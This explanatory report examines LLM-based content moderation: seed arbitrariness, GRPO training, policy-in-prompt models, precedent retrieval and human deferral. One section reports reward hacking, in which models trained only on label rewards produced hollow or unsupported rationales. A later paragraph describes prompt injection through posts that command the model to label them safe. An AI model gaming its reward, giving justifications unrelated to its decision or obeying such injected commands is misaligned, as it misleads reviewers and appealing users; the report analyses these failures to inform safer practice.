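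A post's result can depend on which version of a classifier the platform happened to train. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge tossing a coin, and argue that it violates due process however few cases it affects. The comparison is a little unfair, because a deployed classifier normally gives the same post the same score each time, whereas the result of human review can depend on who is on duty. But different reviewers make different mistakes, while a single classifier repeats its accidental ones on every similar post until the platform replaces it. Replacing it then changes some people's results even though the policy and the labels are the same. A platform can find many of the posts whose results vary by training a few versions and comparing their answers before it deploys one.

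The arbitrariness also affects some subjects more than others. With the first model, about 35% of decisions on anti-LGBTQ speech depended on the seed, compared with about 30% for speech attacking women or men.

### Rewarding answers instead of copying labels

Supervised training on labels teaches a model which answer to give but not how to reach it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and training makes well-rewarded responses more likely. The Meta study by Liu and colleagues is the most detailed public account of its use in moderation. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-8B, which received the written policy along with each post and its account details. They took the three tasks from Meta's own products and identified them only as Task 1, Task 2 and Task 3.

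Their method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), where "policy" is the technical word for the model's behaviour and has nothing to do with content rules. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, so the answers can differ. Each answer gets a reward, and the software works out how much better or worse it was than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

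Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. Suppose the model answers four times, and a correct label scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
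| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When all the rewards are equal, no answer is better than the group's average and the model learns nothing. The software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If a model is right half the time on a post, a group of four answers will include both right and wrong ones 87.5% of the time, but if it is right 95% of the time, this falls to 18.5%.

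This problem is worse in classification than in mathematics because there are so few possible answers. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model predict eight times whether a conference would accept each paper. Only 21.9% of the papers produced a mix of right and wrong answers. Training only on examples with mixed answers, with the classes balanced, reached peak performance three to five times faster than balanced training without that filter. When the classes were not balanced, a model trained on hospital records where 22% of patients were readmitted ended up predicting readmission for just 6%. The imbalance is more severe in moderation.

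### A few hundred labels

In Meta's tests, models trained only by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples (661 for Task 1 and 200 for Task 3) often matched or beat models with supervised training on tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues also added reinforcement learning after supervised training on thousands of examples, which typically raised a model's recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 percentage points. Recall at 90% precision is the share of violations a system catches when its threshold is set so that nine in ten flags are correct. The gain was smaller after supervised training on tens of thousands of examples.

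One explanation is that the model could often reach the right answer before reinforcement learning. On Task 2, a model with supervised training was right 72% of the time when it answered once and 77% of the time when the majority of 32 answers was used. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 82% and 83%. It seems mostly to have made the model choose more consistently among interpretations of the policy it could already produce, and a few hundred labels may be enough for that.

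The method needs fewer labels but more computing, and its results depend heavily on the settings. On Task 1, recall at 90% precision was 0.18 with batches of 128 samples and 0.85 with batches of 2,048. Another Task 1 score rose from 0.17 with eight answers per post to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128.

The comparison with supervised training may also be uneven. Liu and colleagues say that the reinforcement learning examples were of high quality and were sampled in the same way as the data that defined the right answers. They do not say the same about the tens of thousands of supervised examples. If those examples had more labeling mistakes or came from a different mixture of posts, some of reinforcement learning's advantage would come from the data rather than the method.

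Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in a Meta study called *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, trained models to detect misleading advertisements. They used about 120,000 training examples, most of them labelled by a larger model, and tested the models on about 2,000 examples whose labels specialists had corrected. Supervised training did better than reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct label.

| Training method | F1, honest ads | F1, misleading ads |
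|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 75.3 | 92.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, label reward only | 72.4 | 90.7 |

Ahmed and colleagues say that noise in machine-made labels particularly affects reinforcement learning. The arithmetic of GRPO suggests that the damage would occur mainly on borderline posts, where the model's answers are most likely to be mixed and which people also find hard to label. If the answers are mixed, a wrong label reverses every advantage, and the model learns the opposite of what it should. If the model always answers an easy post correctly, a wrong label makes every reward 0 and has no effect. However, the gap in the table is small enough that the experiment needs repeating. Ahmed and colleagues' best system, which used one model to describe an ad and another to judge the description, went from 74.8 to 72.3 to 79.3 on honest ads over three rounds of training.

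Liu and colleagues say their method can surpass average human performance and approach "expert-level accuracy". They report no score for human reviewers or experts on any of the three tasks, so the study supports neither comparison. They also do not report what share of the test posts violated the policy, and the precision figures depend on that share.

### Sixty-one examples

Liu and colleagues then tried to find out which examples the model learned from. Before training, they had Qwen3-8B answer each of 677 Task 1 examples six times. They sorted the examples by whether the answers agreed and trained a model on each subset.

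| Training examples | Number | F1 (confidence interval) | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 (0.86–0.89) | 0.85 |
| All except those always answered wrongly | 601 | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) | 0.84 |
| Always answered correctly | 566 | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) | 0.80 |
| Mixed answers | 61 | 0.88 (0.86–0.89) | 0.90 |

Training on the 61 mixed examples worked as well as training on the full set, as expected from the arithmetic of GRPO. The printed sizes of 566 easy examples, 61 mixed ones and 76 that the model always got wrong add up to 703, not 677. The table's 601 is 677 minus 76, and subtracting the 61 mixed examples leaves 540 easy ones, so 566 is the most likely error. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between the 61 examples and the full set, but it makes the easy subset harder to interpret.

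In the study's table, removing the always-wrong examples lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.86, and performance improved only when the easy examples were removed as well. This conflicts with the study's text, which says that removing the always-wrong examples consistently improved performance.

Perhaps most usefully for a platform, it can find the mixed examples without labels, by running the model several times on unlabelled posts and sending experts only those on which the answers differ. This is active learning again, except that it selects posts by disagreement between answers instead of a score near 0.5, and it has the same weakness. The model gave the same wrong answer six times on 76 of the 677 posts (11%), and experts would never see those posts under this method.

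Studies of training on mathematics problems disagree about how hard the examples should be. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that medium difficulty worked best and that training on hard problems alone lowered average scores by 1 to 11 points. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found the hardest examples most useful, because they kept producing mixed rewards after the model had mastered the easier ones. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) got the best results by starting with medium examples and moving to somewhat harder ones, but moving to even harder examples made the model worse.

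These findings are easier to reconcile if a post's usefulness for training depends on whether the model sometimes gets it right. If the model is right about a post 5% of the time, six attempts have only a 26% chance of including a correct answer, so the post will usually look hopeless. With 64 attempts the chance is 96%, and the post becomes useful for training. A model can also fail on a post every time because the label is wrong, a problem that is rare in mathematics. The failures therefore include both posts with bad labels and posts where the model misunderstands the rules. *BLM-Guard* (2026), which trained a model to moderate video ads, deliberately collected the examples that its model failed in all four attempts. Having an expert check such examples seems wiser than discarding them or training on them as they stand.

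### When only the label counts

Meta rewarded its model only for the final label, which led to reward hacking, where a model gets the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. During training, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to under 50, and ended up as little more than "true" or "false". Nothing in training preserved the reasoning, because the reward did not depend on it.

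The explanations that remained could be misleading. In models that had supervised training first, reinforcement learning produced well-organised rationales that supported the expected label but had no basis in the post or the policy. Liu and colleagues checked for this with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a separate model that detects unsupported claims. The measured rate of factual errors sometimes fell, but mainly because shorter explanations contained fewer statements that could be wrong. Models trained without the supervised stage increasingly ignored or invented instructions. A platform that shows such an explanation to a reviewer, or to a user who appeals, could be giving them a justification that had little to do with the decision.

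Liu and colleagues' remedy was a reward with four equally weighted parts:

- accuracy, for the correct final label
- format, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required structure
- length, for keeping the reasoning within a target range
- a rubric, for reasoning that follows the instructions and applies the policy's criteria properly, as judged by an LLM or from human annotations

They compared versions of the reward on Task 1.

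| Reward | Qwen3-8B, F1 (interval) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, F1 (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Accuracy, format and length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| All four parts | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

F1 rose by 12 or 13 points from the simplest reward to the full one. The intervals overlap for both models, but the difference could still be real, particularly as both models improved by a similar amount. A post-by-post comparison of the versions' answers would test this better, but the study does not report one. The evidence for the length reward alone is weak, since it did not help Qwen3-8B. Even with all four parts of the reward, precision was 0.54 for both models, so nearly half of the flags in the test were wrong.

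These scores are also hard to reconcile with those from the experiment on 61 examples. Qwen3-8B has an F1 of 0.61 on Task 1 here but 0.87 in that experiment, and the study does not explain the difference. The intervals in the second experiment are several times narrower, so the two experiments probably used different test data.

Equal weights in GRPO can reward a wrong answer as much as a correct one. If each part of the reward is pass or fail, a wrong label with reasoning that passes the rubric earns 0.75, the same as a correct label with reasoning that fails it. If all four answers in a group are wrong but two pass the rubric, those two get an advantage of +1, the same as a correct answer gets in the first row of the earlier table. Such cases may be uncommon, since good reasoning should usually lead to the right label, but how uncommon depends on the quality of the judge. *Xuanwu* (2026),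 an industrial moderation model trained with a three-part reward, partly avoids the problem by rewarding correct transcription of the violating text hidden in an image, which software can check. Its recall on images designed to evade detection rose from 76.4% to 82.8%, though a gain in recall alone could come with more false alarms.

### Scores that are nearly always 0 or 1

Training a model to reason before it answers also makes thresholds less useful to a platform. The score is the probability the model assigns to the word "true" or "false" at the end of its response. By then the reasoning usually already contains the conclusion, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 even when the post is borderline. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore changes very little, and the platform can no longer use it to trade precision for recall.

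Meta tried two remedies. The first was to have the model reason through the same post several times and average the scores. If four attempts give 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.02, the average is 0.75, which reflects an uncertainty that no single attempt revealed. On Task 2, this raised recall at 90% precision by 0.03 to 0.05 over the model's most likely answer. A single randomly sampled answer already gave a gain of 0.03, so averaging added at most 0.02. Going beyond about four attempts brought no further benefit, and each attempt takes as much computation as the first.

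The other remedy is to ask for a first decision, then answers to specific questions, such as whether the post contains a web address, and then a final decision. Scores from this procedure were spread more evenly between 0 and 1. On Task 3, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.77 to 0.89, and recall at 90% precision (the share of violations caught when nine in ten flags are correct) rose from 0.05 to 0.59. Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for this result and report it for only one task, but the improvement is far larger than the one from averaging, and the procedure needs only one response per post.

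## Showing the model the written policy and past cases

A platform can give an LLM the current policy along with each post and ask whether the post violates the policy, instead of training a model on labels. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), Palla, Redondo García and colleagues named this approach after the prompt, the text the model receives. The prompt can also include past decisions as precedents.

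### Using disagreements to repair the policy

The procedure that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023 used the model to find faults in the policy as well as to label posts:

1. Policy experts choose a small number of examples and label them according to the policy.
2. GPT-4 receives the policy and labels the same examples without the experts' answers.
3. The experts look at the examples where the labels differ, ask GPT-4 for its reasons, and rewrite any passage that turns out to be unclear.
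4. GPT-4 labels the examples again under the new text, and the experts repeat the process until they are satisfied with the policy.

For instance, an expert might label the post with the South Carolina caption as permitted, while GPT-4 labels it a threat because of the words "kill you". The expert could then add an exception for sarcasm about what lawmakers want.

OpenAI said this loop shortened policy development from months to hours. That is plausible for the drafting, because nobody has to retrain a review team between versions. But a disagreement between the model and an expert doesn't show what went wrong. The text may be ambiguous, the model may have misread clear text, or the expert may have relied on an unwritten understanding. The experts also revise the policy until the labels match, so a good match on those examples partly reflects the revising. They need fresh examples to test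 the finished policy.

GPT-4 was too slow and expensive to run on every post, so OpenAI suggested using its labels to fine-tune a much smaller model. But this again fixes the moderation standard at training time.

### Models built to apply any policy

General LLMs were not especially good at this at first. Willner and Chakrabarti reported in early 2024 that the models lost track of long instructions and that the layout of the policy affected the results. Because the models tended to put a post in the first category that fitted, they advised putting the most common category first, which usually meant describing permitted content before prohibited content. They also called for LLMs that specialise in interpreting policies.

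The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in October 2025, take a policy and a piece of text, write out their reasoning and return a decision. They are public counterparts of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with the company's general models of the time.

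| Model | Correct on every policy in the prompt | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat (chatbot queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The percentages in the first column look low because the prompt contained several policies and the model had to match the experts' label on all of them. A model that was right on each of five policies 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. The extra training raised this score by almost 14 points for the larger model but raised F1 on the two public collections by only 2.5 and 2.6 points. One explanation is that a model can label most of the public examples correctly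 with a general sense of what is harmful, but has to read the policies to apply several unfamiliar ones at once.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so showing the model the policy is most attractive for new rules and for harms with few examples. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing, as much as 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. As with Meta's models, the written reasoning can include rules that are not in the policy.

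Policy length is another constraint. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best in early testing, although the model can still give reasonable results at about 10,000. At roughly three quarters of an English word per token, Meta's 26,298 words would come to about 35,000 tokens. A platform with rules that long has to split or shorten them. Whoever shortens them decides which exceptions to drop, and if they are split, each further policy in the same prompt slightly lowers accuracy. The guide also recommends including four to six borderline examples, providing a route to human review for unclear cases, and avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually".

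Newer models extend the same idea. *SingGuard* (2026) covers images as well as text, and can either return a quick label or work through the rules one by one. *AdaGuard* (2026) returns a list of the rules violated, which requires close attention to wording because a failed attempt breaks a rule against attempting something but not a rule against completing it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies GRPO, the reinforcement learning method Meta used, to teach a model to judge images under whichever policy it receives.

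### Training on policies that contradict each other

A model can get many moderation decisions right without using the policy, because it has already learned roughly what hate speech looks like. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, a small model released in December 2025, in a way designed to make this shortcut fail.

They first needed policies clear enough to give one right answer for each post, and they tested clarity by writing every policy twice:

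1. The team drafted a policy by hand.
2. Claude 3 Opus rewrote it, changing as much of the language as possible while keeping the meaning, and the team tidied the result.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool running on GPT-4, labelled the same posts under each version.
4. The team set aside the posts that got the same label twice. For the rest, they decided which label was more faithful to the original policy.
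5. They revised the policy to remove the ambiguities they had found, and repeated the process with a new rewording.
6. They stopped when the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9, then corrected remaining discrepancies by hand.

This saves a lot of expert time, because people read only the posts whose labels changed when the wording changed. But if GPT-4 misreads a rule in the same way under both wordings, the labels match and nobody checks them. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the 0.9 standard in places as agreement between human raters, but the procedure measures how consistently GPT-4 labels posts under the two wordings.

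The team then turned each finished policy into a family of conflicting ones. They wrote four variants, from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing prohibitions and exceptions. In some subject areas they also made three to five small changes to each version, such as dropping one group from the list of protected groups. This produced about 15 to 25 policies from one original, each with its own labels for the same posts. If a post violates 10 of 20 policies, a model that ignores the policy text and always gives the same answer for that post will be right only half the time, so it has to use the policy to do better.

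CoPE is a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. It returns a 0 or 1 in under a fifth of a second, without any reasoning. The team tested CoPE and GPT-4o on posts and policy variants that they had kept out of CoPE's training. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o.

| Type of content | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 87% |
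| Toxic speech | 93% | 87% | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 30% |
| Hate speech, outside collection (Ethos) | 80% | 88% | 84% | 84% |

CoPE only equals GPT-4o in the bottom row, which is the fairest comparison. In the other rows, CoPE had an advantage because the policies and labels came from the same process that produced its training data. Matching GPT-4o with a model that runs on a single consumer graphics card is still a considerable achievement. The training also covered violent threats and drug sales, but Chakrabarti and colleagues give no separate scores for these categories. They tested only American English.

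They do not know why harassment was so much harder, but suggest that inconsistent data or the nature of the problem could be the cause. Harassment often depends on who is speaking to whom and what happened earlier, which a single post may not reveal.

The team also left out every rule that required judging whether a claim was true or what its author intended. This excludes most misinformation policy. A policy of CoPE's kind would get the South Carolina caption right only if somebody had foreseen such sarcasm and described it in terms of the words on the page. Chakrabarti and colleagues see some value in the restriction, because it forces policy writers to state their criteria. That is a fair point, but the scores near 0.9 apply to the rules that were easiest to make precise, so a platform shouldn't expect them across its whole policy.

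### Rules or examples

If a rule is hard to put into words, a platform could show the model past decisions instead. In September 2026, Majumdar and colleagues compared showing a model the written policy with showing it past decisions, using ModerationBench, a collection of 4,000 Bluesky posts. A quarter of the posts were a random sample, a quarter had moderation labels from Bluesky, and a quarter had no label but closely resembled the labelled ones. The rest came from verified organisations and were expected to be harmless. Two of the researchers labelled each post and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was high (kappa of 0.81), but none of the labels came from expert moderators.

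For the first approach, the models received Bluesky's category descriptions, the reasons for its rules and the details of how to apply them. For the second, they received category descriptions, ten typical examples of each kind of violation from Bluesky's own decisions, and ten safe posts. These are the F1 scores on the random sample:

| Model | Full written policy | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
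| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts violated the policy, so small differences in this table mean very little. The published percentages fit a scored set of 988 posts with 24 violations, which suggests that a few posts were dropped. Based on those counts, Gemini 3.5 caught 16 violations with either approach. It wrongly flagged 13 permitted posts with the written policy and 14 with the examples, and that one extra post explains the difference between 0.60 and 0.59.

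The approaches differ more clearly in speed and cost. With examples, Gemma 4 ran more than six times slower because it had to process all the example images for every post. The bill for labelling the collection was 2.7 times higher with Gemini 3.5 and 32 times higher with GPT-5.6.

Detailed rules helped every model. With only the category descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky's entire policy is only about 4,000 tokens, so this result may not conflict with OpenAI's advice to keep policies short. Palla and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy generally rose as they added facts and examples to a policy, but a wordier version of the same policy did worst of the styles they tried. Making a policy longer appears to help when it adds information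 and hurt when it doesn't.

The Bluesky comparison also included Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety classifier from Meta. On the random posts, it had an F1 of 0.14 with its built-in categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from. With its built-in categories, it also flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations. Meta built Llama Guard to check chatbot conversations, so its poor results on social media posts are not very surprising. The result for Shieldstral is more worrying for this approach, because its developers had trained it to accept different policies. It caught 23 of the 24 violations but flagged about a third of all the random posts, for an F1 of 0.13. Its general counterpart, Mistral, scored 0.35.

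Majumdar and colleagues also compared the models with Bluesky's own system. The comparison is uninformative for the posts that resembled labelled ones, because the researchers had chosen only posts that Bluesky had left unlabelled. Its system could therefore only have an F1 of 0, compared with 0.83 for Gemini 3.5. More usefully, the researchers considered about 35% of these posts to be violations.

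### Looking up similar cases

The examples in that experiment were the same for every post. A system can instead search its past decisions for the cases most like each post. When Majumdar and colleagues tried this, performance fell sharply because the models flagged too many posts, especially as rude.

A month later, Mazzoni and Failla got better results. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that accept written instructions but return a choice or a probability instead of generating text. Each model decided whether a post broke a rule and, if so, which one. The researchers gave it the complete list of rules, with or without the five most similar past cases, so that any difference in results came from the cases. The table gives the percentage of decisions that were exactly right.

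| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Wider set of Reddit communities | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

The cases raised Jev's score by 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points. Laya improved on the hate speech policy, from a very low base, but hardly changed on the Reddit tests. Jev's scores are not high either. Half the Reddit comments broke no rule, so a system that always answered "no rules broken" would be right 50% of the time.

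Mazzoni and Failla also tested a text version of the Bluesky collection, with descriptions in place of images. The five nearest cases raised Jev's F1 from 0.73 to 0.79, although similar cases had made the models in the original experiment worse. Two differences between the experiments probably explain this. The original experiment gave the model ten similar violations for every category, but the ten safe examples were not chosen for their similarity, so nearly all the relevant precedents supported flagging. In the later experiment, the nearest cases could be safe or unsafe. They also carried the researchers' own labels, which served as the right answers in the test, whereas the original precedents carried Bluesky's labels, about one in six of which the researchers disagreed with.

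Precedents can therefore improve a model's score by bringing its answers closer to past decisions, even if it understands the rule no better. In one version of the hate speech test, Mazzoni and Failla removed the written rules, replaced the policy names on the precedents with arbitrary codes, and limited the answers to codes that appeared in those precedents. Jev was right 52.5% of the time, slightly more than with the full rules and cases. It could do this by matching each post to similar precedents, without knowing what the policies prohibited.

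A model that copies precedents will repeat past reviewers' consistent mistakes, just as a trained classifier does. Models differ in how readily they follow precedents. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested seven models on requests for approval under written rules, a task similar to moderation. Four followed the recorded outcomes of closely similar cases, and DeepSeek did so even when told not to rely on them. The study detected no such tendency in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. A platform can run the same check by reversing the labels on some precedents and counting how many decisions change.

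*Case as Judge*, from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, relies more heavily on precedent, labeling each post by a vote among similar past cases. One model condenses the post into its main claim and the phrases most likely to matter. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases among 40,000. Each case has its own minimum similarity, and if the post meets it, the case's current label gets a vote. The post receives the label with the most votes, or goes to a person if no case qualifies. When the policy changes, experts relabel the affected cases without changing the models.

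The researchers tested this on posts about hostility between men and women, before and after a policy change that added exceptions. The posts were sorted into four levels of risk, and the figures are averages over those levels.

| Method | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Votes of past cases | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5 | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
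| Qwen3.5 with the policy in its prompt | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

Voting adapted far better than the fine-tuned model, but the system received the correct new label for every stored case affected by the change. These made up a fifth of the collection, which would be roughly 8,000 of the 40,000 cases. If the fine-tuned model did not get those labels, as its sharp fall suggests, the comparison partly measures the benefit of having them. Relabelling 8,000 cases is also a lot of work for experts. The method avoids retraining, but it still needs many of the labels that a written policy is supposed to make unnecessary.

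### The effect of wording

A model's decisions can depend on how the policy in its prompt is worded. Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini several versions of the same policy and 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version had almost identical average accuracy, 78.90% and 78.97%, but they led to different decisions on some of the same requests. Gomez and colleagues found the same problem with random seeds, but here a minor edit to the policy could cause it.

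A trained classifier has some protection against this because no single label has much influence over it, but a prompt has no such redundancy. It can also be hard to tell whether a bad decision came from the policy's wording or the model's reading of it. Palla and colleagues recommend testing each policy in several phrasings and recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it. CoPE's developers used a similar test to find ambiguous passages before training. A platform could also run two wordings on live posts and send posts that get different answers to human reviewers, although this doubles the computation.

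Newer models may be more consistent. Majumdar and colleagues found that 95% to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed how much of Bluesky's policy it received, which is a bigger change than rewording. But different models still apply the same text differently. Gemma 4 labeled a crude insult about Christ as intolerance, while Qwen 3.5 labeled it as rude, and each relied on a different part of the policy. When two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision in such disputes, their agreement was low (kappa of 0.27). Better models won't settle these disagreements if the policy supports both answers.

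Palla and colleagues also worry that platforms will start to write the rules that models handle best and drop those that need context. CoPE's exclusion of intent and truth is a small example. Platforms already wrote black-and-white rules for their human reviewers before they used LLMs. But a model that could reliably apply more flexible rules would remove one reason for writing them that way.

### Who discusses the rules

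In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) make a broader objection, that moderation is a form of government as well as a way of sorting posts. Moderators discuss hard cases, learn how their community uses words, and change the rules in response. If a model applies the rules, people do less of this, and the rules may change to fit what the model can handle. A model also can't take responsibility for a decision. They conclude that LLMs should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation.

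The argument is strongest for communities run by volunteers, where the people who apply the rules often wrote them. It is weaker for large platforms, where frontline reviewers already have little discretion. OpenAI's loop may add some deliberation there because experts have to explain why they disagree with a model, but it involves only policy staff, not the users subject to the rules. Chakrabarti and colleagues expect cheap models that can read a policy to help small communities enforce their own standards instead of accepting a large platform's. Neither group has tested its prediction on a real community.

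Neumann and colleagues also point out that a policy in a prompt is an instruction that a model may fail to follow. The company that built the model may have given it other instructions that take priority. A user can also attempt prompt injection by writing a post that contains commands to the model, such as an order to label the post safe. OpenAI ran a related test in which one message told the model not to say a certain phrase and a second message tried to make it say the phrase. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both less often than the models they came from. The test covered chat rather than moderation, but OpenAI recommends the same layout for moderation, with the policy in the first message and the user's post in the second. A platform should test such a model on posts that contain commands before letting it act without review.

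## Dividing decisions between models and people

Whether a model should act without review depends on the post, and a platform can work out which posts qualify from what its mistakes cost. Suppose it costs 10 to leave up a violating post, 5 to remove a permitted one and 1 to have a person review a post, and suppose reviewers are always right. If a post violates the policy with probability p, the expected costs are:

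- 10p for keeping it without review
- 5(1 − p) for removing it without review
- 1 for sending it to a reviewer

Keeping a post has a lower expected loss than reviewing it if p, the probability that the post violates policy, is below 10%. Removing it has a lower expected loss than reviewing it if p is above 80%. People should review posts between those thresholds. Review reduces expected loss the most when p is one third, where keeping and removing the post would each have an expected loss of 3.33.

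Choosing 10 and 5 is a judgement about the policy goal, because it treats one missed violation as equal in harm to two wrongful removals. For a rule against credible death threats, a platform might raise the value for a miss from 10 to 50, which would lower the bottom threshold to 2%.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If they get a share e of posts wrong, the expected loss from a review is 1 + e × (10p + 5(1 − p)), so fewer posts are worth reviewing.

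| Reviewers' error rate | Keep below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 80% |
| 10% | 16% | 64% |
| 20% | 22% | 50% |
| 30% | 29% | 38% |

If reviewers are wrong more than 35% of the time, no post is worth reviewing. The relevant error rate is for posts between the thresholds, which are probably harder to judge than average. The three abortion posts that Meta's reviewers misjudged were of this kind.

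### Scores as probabilities

The thresholds work only if the model's scores are calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) uses the standard definition, which is that a share p of the decisions a model makes with confidence p should be correct. If 20% of the posts that a model scores at 0.05 violate the policy, the platform will keep those posts at an average cost of 2 each, when reviewing them would have cost 1 each.

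A platform can check calibration by having people label a random sample of ordinary traffic, and can then adjust the scores to match. Scores often need correction because training on collections rich in violations inflates them, and models that reason before answering tend to give scores close to 0 or 1. In their October 2026 tests, Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev's confidence could help select posts for review in several settings but was not consistently calibrated. Laya's confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

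Another option is to train a second model to estimate whether the first one is right. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this using the probabilities behind an LLM's answer, its stated confidence, and whether it flagged the evidence or the policy's definition as inadequate. These flags also help with routing, since a post with missing context can go to a senior reviewer and a gap in the policy can go to the people who write it.

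Bachar and colleagues report that their system cost $38 when GPT-4o-mini labelled OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, compared with $132 for the best simple confidence rule and $127 for trusting the model every time. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves the error's cost out of the total and then also subtracts that cost from the cost of the review. Judging by the published figures, the system caught about 100 of 150 errors with 148 reviews. Counting the benefit once gives a cost of about $122 for the system and $219 for the simple rule.

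The second model was therefore much better at choosing which decisions to review, but the savings from review barely exceeded its cost. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so reviewing a decision is worthwhile only if the decision is at least 64% likely to be wrong. About 68% of the reviewed decisions were wrong. The same system would be much more valuable if reviews cost less or errors cost more.

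### Learning where people do better

So far, reviewers have been equally good at every kind of post. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, dropped this assumption. In learning to defer, a model can either answer or pass the post to a person, and it learns which to do from examples that include both the right label and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag treated "defer" as an extra label and used this loss:

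loss = −log(probability of the right label) − c × log(probability of deferring)

Here c is 1 if the person was right and 0 if wrong. Training therefore rewards deferral only when the person labelled the example correctly. The ideal system defers when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If a model gives its best answer for a post a 75% chance of being right, it should defer to reviewers who get such posts right 90% of the time, but not to reviewers who don't know the dialect and so are right only 60% of the time.

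Training a model to classify and to defer to people at the same time lets a small model concentrate on the cases people get wrong. In a test on images with only 2,000 training examples, this method was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a system that trained separate models to predict the answer and the expert's reliability, then compared their confidence. The advantage nearly disappeared on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, where joint training scored 92.9%, separate training 92.4% and the classifier alone 89.5%. The tweet test used simulated reviewers, which were given the right label for 75% of tweets in African American English and 90% of other tweets, and guessed the rest.

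The experiment also found a fairness problem. With simulated reviewers who were equally good on both groups of tweets, the classifier alone had a false positive rate 22.6 percentage points higher for African American English, and the reviewers alone had a gap of 3 points. When the separately trained system divided the tweets between them, the gap grew to 44.9 points, and joint training did not significantly reduce it. A platform therefore has to measure errors for the whole system, because testing the model and the reviewers separately can miss such a problem.

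### A limited number of reviewers

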